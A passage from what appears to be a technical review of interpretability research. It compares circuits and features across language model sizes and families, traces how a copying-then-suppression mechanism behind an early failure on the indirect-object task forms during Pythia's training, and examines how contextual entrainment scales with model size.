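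They also report that ablating the universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others has little effect. The second finding is hard to accept as stated, because the others make up about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, and Wang and colleagues found that removing the MLP blocks after the first destroyed GPT-2 small's performance on IOI.

Roles or algorithms could be much more similar across models than individual neurons are. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two models can learn the same feature but spread it over their neurons differently. Finding that at most 5% of neurons are universal therefore does not mean that 95% or more of the mechanisms differ.

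### How much do training runs vary by chance?

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to measure how much models of the same size differ. With the originals, there are ten runs per size. The new runs use the same data and settings but different initial parameters and a different order of the training text.

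Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers on multiple-choice tests using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa stayed at about 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean two runs give the same answer about 63% of the time. Kappa was higher around step 1,000, at 0.7, but the researchers suspect this was because all the runs were making the same mistakes.

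Average accuracy was much more consistent, except in two of the ten 410M runs, which had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If either had been the only run at that size, accuracy would have seemed to dip at 410M.

Multiple runs can also show that a trend is real. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, especially in the smallest models. A late decline in a small model, like the one Tigges and colleagues saw at 70M, is therefore less likely to be an accident of one run.

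The comparison would work the same way for circuits. In a hypothetical example, if circuits for one task contained between 20 and 40 heads across ten runs of the 160M model, a single 410M run with 38 heads would not be evidence that circuits grow with size, even if the original 160M run had only 22. Van der Wal and colleagues did not trace circuits, so researchers would have to measure this spread for each task. They would also have no such baseline above 410M, where training ten copies takes a lot of compute and some of the differences described earlier appear, such as the growing importance of function-vector heads.

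### Successor heads and a 70-billion-parameter model

The best evidence that roles recur across families is successor heads, which map an item to the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues found them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2, which differ in training data, tokenizer and size. Their test uses only the weights, so it works on any transformer. They pass a token through the model's embedding and first MLP block, then directly through one head.

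Gould and colleagues then studied the strongest successor head in Pythia 1.4B. Its input contains features for the last digit of an item's position in its series, so "2", "32", "172", "second" and "February" share a feature. They trained a simple classifier on numbers alone, and it correctly identified this digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as days, months and letters. They report similar number features in other models, but most of the detailed evidence comes from this one head.

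The weights-only test shows what a head would do if it attended to a given token, but not when the model uses the head or which other components it works with. Successor heads also do a simple job that is useful in almost any large collection of text. A mechanism that a model needs less often might not recur so widely.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) shows that circuit methods also work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model nearly six times the size of the largest Pythia. The researchers studied how Chinchilla gives the right letter in a multiple-choice test once it has identified the right answer. Using activation patching and other standard methods, they found a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "second item", but this explained only part of what the heads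 did when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random ones. The study covers one model, so it provides no evidence about whether smaller models use the same circuit.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, directly compared circuits in two model families, using three Pythia models and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. He ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance. He tested factual recall twice, once on facts that every model in the family knew and once on all the facts that the model being tested knew.

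| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall, shared facts | Factual recall, own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. In Pythia, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. Damage to that shared set affects all of them, creating a bottleneck that Pythia doesn't have.

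The ablation counts are not comparable, though, because ablating one shared set in Qwen2.5 disables its whole group of heads, as Venkatesh notes in an appendix. One ablation removes 6 of 336 heads in the 1.5B model, but 1 of 384 in Pythia 1.4B. The difference on IOI disappears when we count heads instead, since a single ablation in Qwen2.5 removes six or seven heads and Pythia needs only two to five. On induction, the six ablations in the two larger Qwen2.5 models could remove up to 36 and 42 heads, more than the 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. A large difference remains only for factual recall, though Pythia 6.9B needs just four ablations on its own set of facts.

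The Qwen2.5 results for factual recall have another problem. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the decisive ablation is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on its output, so the ablation may damage the model's processing of text in general. General damage would explain why the same group of heads comes out as the most important for both IOI and factual recall in each of these models, although the two tasks have little in common. Venkatesh's controls do not rule out this explanation because they ablate heads in other layers. A better control would ablate the same layer-0 heads and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

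Some of the measurements also look fragile:

- The Pythia models' average logit difference on IOI was only 0.29 to 0.55 before any ablation, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in Wang and colleagues' study. Small absolute changes therefore become large percentages, and Venkatesh ranked the heads using just 20 sentences.
- Pythia 160M failed the induction task altogether, so its entry in the table is not a circuit size. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the same model got at least 92.9% of prompts right on a similar copying task.
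- For factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the paper's table gives one ablation, while its text gives one in one place and eight in another.

The last inconsistency matters because Venkatesh claims that factual recall changes abruptly between 0.5B and 1.5B, from a more distributed circuit to a single bottleneck. Other evidence does suggest a difference, since ablating all of layer 0 reduces accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. But with only one model below the supposed threshold, an abrupt change would look the same as a gradual one.

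Even with better measurements, this comparison could not isolate the effect of architecture because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual recall prompts differ too. Pythia had to complete a sentence, while Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. Isolating the effect would require two models trained the same way, one with shared keys and values and one without. The architectural explanation is plausible, but so far the results mainly show that researchers need to count the same unit in every model before comparing circuit sizes.

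### Comparing features instead of heads

Comparing features avoids this counting problem because features do not depend on how an architecture divides attention into heads. Researchers usually extract them with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. But two sparse autoencoders can learn mostly different features even when only their random seeds differ.

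*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which translate between its activations and the shared features. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. One model's features explained 74.9% of the variance when used to reconstruct another model's activations.

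These results show that a common dictionary can describe four model families well, but they don't show that the models would develop the same features independently. Training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing one model from another, so some of the agreement comes from the method. The stronger evidence is that the models still selected largely the same features when each selected them separately. All four models have about 1 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the similarity holds across sizes.

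A crosscoder also learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes crosscoders trained on two or three checkpoints of a model at once. Training one on a pair of checkpoints takes about six hours on a single GPU. Researchers can therefore follow features through training with little compute, but they would still have to intervene on a feature to show that a circuit uses it.

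*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) covered a wider range of sizes, with twelve models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, Jeong extracted a direction in the activations for each of 21 emotions and measured how similar every pair of directions was. Across five of the six families, these patterns of similarity had correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The sixth, Gemma 3 1B, correlated with the others at only about 0.20 before fine-tuning, but nearly all its activations point in almost the same direction, which makes the measure unreliable.

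Two of the models with similar patterns, from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, had opposite results on tests of compliance. Jeong infers from the similar patterns that the difference in behaviour arises outside the emotion representations, but he didn't trace circuits to confirm this. The measurements also depend heavily on how the directions are extracted. In Mistral 7B, directions extracted while the model processed a passage had a correlation of only 0.09 with those extracted while it wrote one.

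### Feature circuits for memory in Qwen3

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of feature circuits across model sizes. It studies AI agents that keep notes about a user between conversations, and covers three operations: Write, in which the model extracts a fact from a conversation; Manage, in which it decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a note; and Read, in which it answers a question from the stored notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues traced circuits in four sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 3, using transcoders, which replace each MLP block with a network of individual features.

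To test a circuit, they switched off its ten most frequent features and measured how much the probability of the model's own top answer changed. They then did the same with ten random features from the same layers. The difference between the two changes is the causal gap, which is close to zero if the circuit's features matter no more than random ones.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
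| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model has a detectable circuit for Manage but not for Write or Read. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a note before they can reliably extract or use its content. At every size from 4B upwards, Write and Read share a group of features in the last few layers.

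The smallest model may still have a mechanism for Write and Read despite the near-zero gaps, since Qwen3 0.6B extracts 54% of the facts and answers 34% of the questions correctly. The computation may run through attention, which the method holds fixed, or through more features than the ten the researchers switched off. The order also depends on the prompt. In a second memory system, which asks for structured keywords instead of sentences, Write already has a clear causal gap at 0.6B.

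The decline above 4B comes partly from switching off the same number of features in every model. When Mao and colleagues switched off 100 features instead of 10, the gap for Write rose from 0.22 to 0.36 in the 8B model and from 0.35 to 0.41 in the 14B model, but barely changed in the 4B model. They conclude that larger models spread the computation over more features. Even with 100 features switched off, though, the gap in the 8B model is only half that in the 4B model. The rest of the decline could come from features outside those 100, or from components that can compensate for the missing ones.

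In one example from this study, Qwen3 0.6B mistakenly overwrites a note about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model leaves the note unchanged. Mao and colleagues traced only examples that the models got right, so their circuits do not explain the smaller model's error. To explain it, they would need to trace this example in both models and compare the circuits.

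## What caused a failure that faded during Pythia's training?

Dahiya and Blondin compared early checkpoints of Pythia models, which make an error on IOI, with late checkpoints of the same models, which rarely make it. The early checkpoints prefer the name that the sentence repeats, although the other name is correct. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the models learn to copy names from the prompt before they learn to suppress the repeated one. This is the best-supported causal account so far of a language model failure that appears and then fades.

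### A period of below-chance accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of prompts on which the model scores the right name higher than the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%. Pythia 160M starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), and later rises to nearly 100%. The 410M model falls as low as 29.3%, also at step 2,000, and the 1B model falls to 36.3% at step 1,000. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor and the last checkpoint the mature model.

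The 160M model kept getting better at predicting text while its accuracy on IOI fell and recovered. Its loss on a fixed sample of text from the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't reflect a general problem with training, and a researcher who tracked only the loss would have missed it. The scoring rule doesn't explain the drop either, because the average logit difference also turns negative, reaching −0.753 at the 160M model's lowest point.

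A user would hardly notice this failure, though, because both names are unlikely continuations. At its lowest point, the 160M model gives the repeated name a higher average probability than the right name, but only 2.4% versus 1.2%. On 98.7% of prompts, its top choice is some other word.

The preference is very repeatable. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine extra 160M runs from PolyPythias that Dahiya and Blondin tested, with floors that ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. In the original 160M model, the floor was 30.0% with new sentence templates and 34.2% with new templates and new names. On 34 sentences that they wrote by hand with more varied grammar, accuracy was 2.9% at 160M and 14.7% in both larger models. The drop also appeared with names two tokens long. Picking the worst checkpoint can exaggerate the drop, so they picked it using one set of names and checked it with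 another, which gave the same checkpoint.

Pythia's released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so the 160M model's true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The researchers trained their own 160M model for 10,000 steps to see the transition in more detail. Its model card, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), lists checkpoints every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. Accuracy in that run was lowest at step 2,850.

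### Disrupting the second mention

To find where in the prompt the problem arises, Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, using activations from a prompt with a third name in that position, such as "Alice gave a drink to". In the 160M model, they patched layers 3 to 5. They then replaced the same activations with random vectors of equal length, and repeated this at three other positions. The table shows the change in logit difference, where a positive number means the intervention shifted the model toward the correct name.

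| Position and replacement | 160M floor | 160M mature |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention, from the matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention, random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention, random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Right name, random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first mention, random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The second mention is the only position where the effect of disruption changes sign. At the floor, disrupting it raises the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, which reverses the model's average preference. In the mature model, the same patch lowers the logit difference from +3.790 to −0.333. The activations at this position therefore go from harmful to essential during training, which Dahiya and Blondin describe as a reversal of their causal role. Random vectors work as well as real activations from another prompt, so the effect comes from removing the original activations,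 not from introducing a new name.

Part of this reversal follows from the behaviour itself. The test prompts balance which of the two names appears twice, so a model with no information from the second mention would have no basis for preferring either name, and its average logit difference would be close to zero. Removing that information therefore has to raise a negative average and lower a positive one. The experiment narrows down where the model carries the information, but it can't identify what in those activations causes the failure.

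One possible cause is a signal that the name has occurred before. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same drop in accuracy, reports that a simple classifier could read this signal from Pythia 160M's activations with 99% accuracy while the model scored 41% on IOI. The classifier already reached about 89% on a model with random parameters, so the 99% is only weak evidence of what the model learned in training. At the point in training where accuracy was lowest, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the direction that encodes repetition. Accuracy fell further, from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%, so that direction isn't the source of the wrong preference.

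They also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost when its two mentions match. If it did, two mentions together would raise the name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. In all four models the increase was smaller than that sum, by 1.05 in the released 160M model. A simpler explanation is that each mention adds some support for its name, so the name mentioned twice ends up ahead. Disrupting either mention at the floor helps the right name, as this explanation predicts.

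### Heads that copy the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads that provide this support. They replaced heads one at a time at the floor and kept those whose replacement improved the standing of the correct name. They then ranked these heads on new prompts and used the same set in all later tests.

To measure the set's combined effect, they replaced each head's output at the final word with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. They averaged over many names because an activation from a single prompt could have changed the answer by carrying a particular name into the model. The averaged prompts shared no names or templates with the test prompts.

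The logit difference can improve just because the repeated name loses support, even if an unrelated name then overtakes the right one. They therefore added a stricter measure:

three-name margin = logit of the right name − the higher of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated name

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they changed the name that the heads read.

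| Model at its floor | Heads in the set | Outputs replaced: logit difference | Outputs replaced: three-name margin | Name swapped: three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | +0.501 | +0.972 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | +0.226 | +0.596 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | +0.139 (unclear) | +0.212 |
| 160M, retrained | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | +0.115 (unclear) | +0.412 |

Replacing the heads' outputs improved the logit difference in all four models. The three-name margin also rose in all four, but its 95% interval includes zero in the two marked "unclear". These intervals are wide partly because the test used only three or four sentence templates, and the calculation accounts for the possibility that results might differ with other templates.

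At 160M, the effect is about as large as the whole wrong preference of −0.753. At 410M it is about 40% of the wrong preference and at 1B about 70%, although these comparisons are rough because the prompts differ. Copying by these heads could explain the entire failure at 160M, but other components probably contribute at 410M.

The researchers selected these heads for being harmful, so it isn't surprising that they remain harmful on new prompts. To test whether similar heads would give the same result, the researchers built 200 comparison sets for each 160M model from heads in the same layers with similar attention patterns and output sizes. In the released model, replacing the selected set raised the logit difference by 1.092 on this test's prompts, while replacing a comparison set never raised it by more than 0.056. The result was much less decisive in the retrained model, where replacing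 the selected set raised the difference by 0.319 and replacing the best comparison set raised it by 0.316.

These results don't show that the heads copy names, because the heads might raise the repeated name's score for some other reason. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads take from the first mention, using information from a prompt that has the other name there. They left everything else unchanged, including the second mention. If the heads copy the name they read, their support should move to the new name, and it did in all four models. At 160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.03 and the new name's rose by 2.26. The three-name margin also improved clearly in every model, which makes this stronger evidence than the first replacement test.

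The 21 copying heads at 160M include 8.2 and 10.7, two of the four heads that Tigges and colleagues classify as name-movers in the finished IOI circuit. They also include 4.6, which acted as a name-mover for part of training. Some of the heads that eventually produce the right answer therefore seem to help produce the wrong one first. This is consistent with Dahiya and Blondin's finding that the 21 heads together went from harmful to useful later in the released 160M model's training.

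### Tracing the suppressing head backward

In the mature models, they replaced each head with its average output and selected the one whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. This was head 8.9 at 160M, 12.12 at 410M and 11.0 at 1B. Tigges and colleagues had independently classified head 8.9 as a copy-suppression head that helps on IOI. They then traced each head through earlier checkpoints. The table shows how much of head 8.9's attention goes from the final word to the second mention of the repeated name, and how strongly its output raises or lowers that name's logit.

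| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct push on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (mature) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

When accuracy is at its lowest, the head puts less than 1% of its attention on the name it will later suppress. A thousand steps later, as accuracy starts to recover, that share is 85%. The 410M model's head changes just as suddenly, from 6.2% at its lowest accuracy to 72.2% at step 3,000, before settling at 33.6%. The 1B model has only two measurements, 1.4% at its lowest accuracy and 52.7% at the end of training, so the timing of the change is unknown.

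Many other parts of the model also change between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so the timing alone doesn't show that suppression caused the recovery. The researchers also selected the head at the end of training, so they could have missed another head that started the recovery and faded later. In the retrained 160M model, they used the same test to track larger sets of copying and suppressing heads. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, but the suppressing heads were not reliably helpful until step 6,000, long after the low point at step 2,850. Other changes could therefore have started the recovery.

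### Transplanting the mature head

The most direct test was a parameter transplant. Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature suppressing head's parameters into the same head at the floor checkpoint. At 160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The mature model's value is +3.790, so

share of the gap closed = (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 35.3%

| Model | Floor | Floor with the mature head | Mature | Gap closed | Accuracy |
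|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 31.7% → 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 29.3% → 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 36.3% → 81.0% |

Transplanting one head's later parameters into the early model is enough to reverse the average preference at all three sizes. Because the transplanted head gets its inputs from the rest of the early model, the result also shows that the early model already produces the inputs this head needs but lacks a head that uses them.

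The effect depends on which mature parameters are copied into the early model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed the gap by 10.7% at 410M and 5.9% at 1B, and widened it slightly at 160M. The researchers excluded the 20 heads that most strongly promote the right name, so this control doesn't rule out a rescue by those heads. In another control, they inserted the mature head's output for each prompt instead of its parameters. At 160M this raised the logit difference by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for another head with output of similar size.

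The early head still had to learn where to attend and what to write. If its output had only been too weak, amplifying it should have fixed the failure. Multiplying the output by 16 at 160M only moved the logit difference from −0.753 to −0.535, and accuracy stayed well below chance at 36.3%.

The rescue is partial, and most of the gap remains at 160M and 1B. At 410M, the researchers also added the mature parameters of the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name, which raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%. Recovery therefore involves promoting the right name better as well as suppressing the wrong one. They did not run this experiment at 160M or 1B.

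### Why the finished circuit would not reveal the cause

A researcher who studied only the mature 160M model would find name-movers that copy the right name and a head that suppresses the repeated one, but no sign that some of the same copying heads once favoured the wrong name. The failure also didn't return when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with its average in the mature models. Accuracy was still 78% at 160M, 90% at 410M and 99% at 1B. The transplant shows that suppression can make the difference between a wrong answer and a right one in the early model, where the other components are less developed. The results from the mature models alone could suggest that suppression only strengthens a preference that is already correct.

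This is consistent with the stable IOI algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, because their measurements begin about five times as far into training as the point where the 160M model's accuracy is lowest. It also shows that circuits from early checkpoints can be meaningful, since the poor performance at that point has an identifiable cause. Accuracy well below chance is a sign that a model is doing something systematic, so circuits at such checkpoints can be worth tracing.

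Other circuits also look different early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the induction heads present when the behaviour first forms have a Jaccard similarity of only about one third with the final set. One of the two strongest early induction heads in the Pythia model later weakens until it barely counts as an induction head. The subject-verb agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues traced also changes its route during training. These studies support the warning about relying on final circuits, but they don't show an early mechanism producing a worse answer.

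### Other models and tasks

The full explanation, which includes the copying heads and the transplanted suppressor, covers only Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. It comes from a paper published in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. For other models and tasks, Dahiya and Blondin have weaker evidence, usually that disrupting information about the repeated name helps early in training and hurts later.

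Every Pythia size from 70M to 12B favors the repeated name at some early checkpoint. Accuracy falls to 29.7% at 2.8B, 32.3% at 6.9B and 42.0% at 12B. The drop at 12B is smaller, but the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers may have missed a lower point. When accuracy was lowest, patching the second mention raised the logit difference by 0.837 at 6.9B and 0.434 at 12B, whereas the same patch lowered it by about 4 in both mature models. In the five models from 70M to 1.4B, the researchers replaced the first MLP block's output with its output on a prompt without the repetition. This helped at every size, though by only 0.149 at 410M.

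The failure therefore fades with training rather than with model size. On the U-shaped tasks in PaLM, the largest fully trained model no longer made errors that medium-sized ones did. On IOI, by contrast, models of all sizes go through the same period of preferring the wrong answer. The smallest, the 70M model, may never leave this period. Its preference for the wrong answer is the strongest, reaching −2.33, and Tigges and colleagues report that it never learns the task.

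Two GPT-2 small models that Stanford researchers trained separately developed in the same order. At step 1,500, their logit differences were −1.475 and −1.741. Replacing the first MLP block's output raised them by 1.123 and 1.472, while replacing the head that later became the main suppressor barely changed them. In the mature models, replacing that head lowered the logit differences by 1.928 and 1.506. The suppressor was a different head in each run, so the order of development seems more consistent than the choice of head.

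The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker. At the one early checkpoint tested, accuracy was 43.7% and the logit difference was −0.220. Patching the second mention raised the logit difference by only 0.045, so most of the wrong preference remained. In the mature model, the same patch lowered the logit difference by 5.137. The patch's effect does change sign, but the early effect is so small that the cause of OLMo's wrong preference remains unclear.

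Dahiya and Blondin tested three other tasks. In the greater-than task, they replaced the activations at the starting year's last two digits with those from a prompt with a different year. At step 1,000, this raised the score by 0.082 at 160M, 0.097 at 410M and 0.319 at 1B. In the mature models, it lowered the score by 0.667 to 0.737. Accuracy at step 1,000 was below chance at 160M and 1B but already 55.3% at 410M, so the effect of an activation can reverse without a period of below-chance accuracy.

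The drop was much deeper on a recall task with prompts such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. A head that suppresses the competing answer in the fully trained model had almost no effect at steps 2,000 and 3,000. This closely resembles the IOI result, but the researchers didn't test whether copying heads cause the wrong answers. They found no reversal on subject-verb agreement, where disrupting the distracting noun had a tiny positive effect throughout training (+0.020 early on and +0.022 at the end).

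### Why does copying develop first?

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why suppression develops after copying. Suppression might be useless until the model has something to suppress. That would fit McDougall and colleagues' definition of copy suppression, which starts with earlier layers predicting a token that is already in the prompt. The order could also come from the training text, if repeating an earlier word is usually a good guess and the exceptions are rarer. McDougall and colleagues don't know why models form copy suppression heads either.

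To test the second idea, Dahiya and Blondin trained small models from scratch and replaced some of their ordinary training text with IOI-style sentences. They then tested the models on names that did not appear in those sentences.

| Share of IOI-style text | Lowest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No drop | 75.7% |

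The drop and recovery appeared only when the task was present but fairly rare, so it is not an unavoidable stage in learning IOI. The drops are shallow, and 45.7% on 300 prompts is only about 1.5 standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. But the pattern recurred in all three training runs at both 5% and 15%, which makes random variation a less likely explanation.

They also built a minimal version of the conflict. Each example has three symbols, and the right answer is the last one unless it repeats the first, in which case the right answer is the middle one. Between 90% and 98% of examples followed the common rule. All ten models they trained fell below chance on the exceptions, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol reversed. So a common copying rule with rare exceptions can produce both results. But a model that learns the common rule first will get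 every exception wrong, so the task almost guarantees the drop. The experiment also doesn't show that Pythia's training text has the same structure.

Two more small models, trained only on web text, developed the harmful half of the pattern. Disrupting the second mention helped the right name at 64 of 65 checkpoints in one model and at all 46 in the other. Neither model later developed a strong preference for the right name, so they provide no evidence about what starts suppression.

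A stronger test would prevent copying from developing and see what happens to suppression. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* comes close to this by training 1B models with Pythia's settings but removing the training signal from repeated sequences, which excludes 31.7% of the tokens. If suppression develops in response to copying, it should appear later or remain weaker in a model trained this way. But the method still trains on the first token of each repeated sequence, so training would still reward repeating a single name. A test for IOI would have to remove that signal too.

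## How do competing mechanisms change as models grow?

On IOI, Pythia models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one, so the balance between the two mechanisms shifts during training. A similar shift across model sizes could worsen or reduce a failure. Suppose one mechanism in a small model adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and another adds 2 to the logit of a wrong one. If the figures in a larger model are 5 and 6, both mechanisms are stronger, but the model now favours the wrong answer. Test scores don't show how strong each mechanism is, so researchers have to measure each one or switch it off in models of several sizes. Most studies so far have either compared behaviour across many sizes or intervened on attention heads in a few models of similar size.

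### Words in the context raise their own scores

A language model gives a higher score to almost any word that has already appeared in its prompt, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, called this contextual entrainment. They measured it by putting a piece of context before a question:

entrainment = the word's logit with the context − its logit without the context

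In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment changes across seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and six Pythia models. Each example in the table comes before the query "The capital of Germany is" and ends with the misleading word. The numbers give the average entrainment of that word.

| Context | Example | 111M | 2.7B | 13B | Exponent | Exponent in Pythia |
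|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.46 | 2.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 4.54 | 3.90 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Unrelated fact | "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.67 | 4.61 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random word | "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.97 | +0.22 | +0.16 |

The exponents come from fitting a power law,

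E(*N*) = *a* · *N*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *a* is a constant and *b* is the exponent. Under a power law, each doubling of model size multiplies the effect by the same factor, 2ᵇ. An exponent of −0.33 means that each doubling lowers entrainment by about 20%, and an exponent of +0.22 means that each doubling raises it by about 16%.

The 13B model is 117 times the size of the 111M model, and 117 to the power −0.33 is 0.21. For false statements, multiplying the 111M model's value of 9.69 by 0.21 gives a prediction of 2.0 for the 13B model, compared with a measured value of 2.30. The same calculation for Pythia starts from 4.85 at 410M and gives 2.03 at 12B, where the measured value is 2.06.

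The law fits less well in the middle of the Cerebras-GPT series. Between 2.7B and 13B, it implies a 40% fall for false statements and a 40% rise for random words, but the measured changes are a 7% fall and a 12% rise. Most of the change had happened by 2.7B, so extending these curves to larger models would be risky. In Pythia, entrainment from false statements kept falling up to 12B.

Cerebras-GPT follows a compute-optimal recipe, in which larger models train on more text, so its trends mix the effects of size and data. The Pythia models all train on the same amount of text, and all four exponents have the same signs as in Cerebras-GPT, which suggests that the direction of the trends doesn't depend on larger models seeing more text.

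### Does more entrainment mean more errors?

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models become better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The second conclusion needs care because entrainment measures the change in one word's score, not whether the model answers correctly. After a random word, the right answer's average lead over that word grows from 5.54 at 111M to 8.24 at 13B. Entrainment more than doubles, but the right answer's score without any context grows faster. After a false statement, the false answer leads by 5.53 at 111M, while the right answer leads by 1.03 at 13B, the only Cerebras-GPT size at which it is ahead on average. In these data, the failure after false statements therefore fades with size, and none of the four contexts produces a failure that gets worse.

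Part of the improvement on false statements also comes from a higher baseline in larger models. Without any context, the false answer's logit rises from 3.65 at 111M to 6.19 at 13B, perhaps because larger models associate Germany more strongly with other German cities. This rise accounts for about a third of the drop in entrainment. Kukreja and colleagues report no consistent trend in the misleading words' logits without context, but a power law fits their seven values for false statements with an R² of about 0.83.

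They explain the opposing trends by proposing that larger models have a stronger tendency both to copy words from the context and to filter out words that conflict with facts learned in training. Only copying would apply to a random word, because a random word doesn't conflict with any of those facts. They inferred both tendencies from behaviour and acknowledge that they did not analyse any heads, layers or circuits.

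The four contexts differ in wording as well as meaning, which allows another explanation. The false statement repeats the wording of the query, so an induction head would promote "Munich", the word that followed the same phrase earlier. It would not promote "Telescope", because nothing in the query matches the text before that word. The results might therefore show that models rely less on induction as they grow, while a more general boost for words in the context gets stronger. A context that repeated the phrase but ended in a random word ("The capital of Germany is telescope") would help to separate the two explanations.

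Newer models give a different result for false statements. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes once it has appeared in the prompt. They compared 20 models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effect fell with size for true statements about something other than the subject of the question, but rose slightly for false statements about the subject itself, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?"

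This means that whether larger models resist false context depends on how researchers phrase the prompt and what they measure. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Liu and Chu average over every word in the sentence, and most words in a false statement are not themselves false. Their question also doesn't repeat the statement's wording.

### The heads behind distraction

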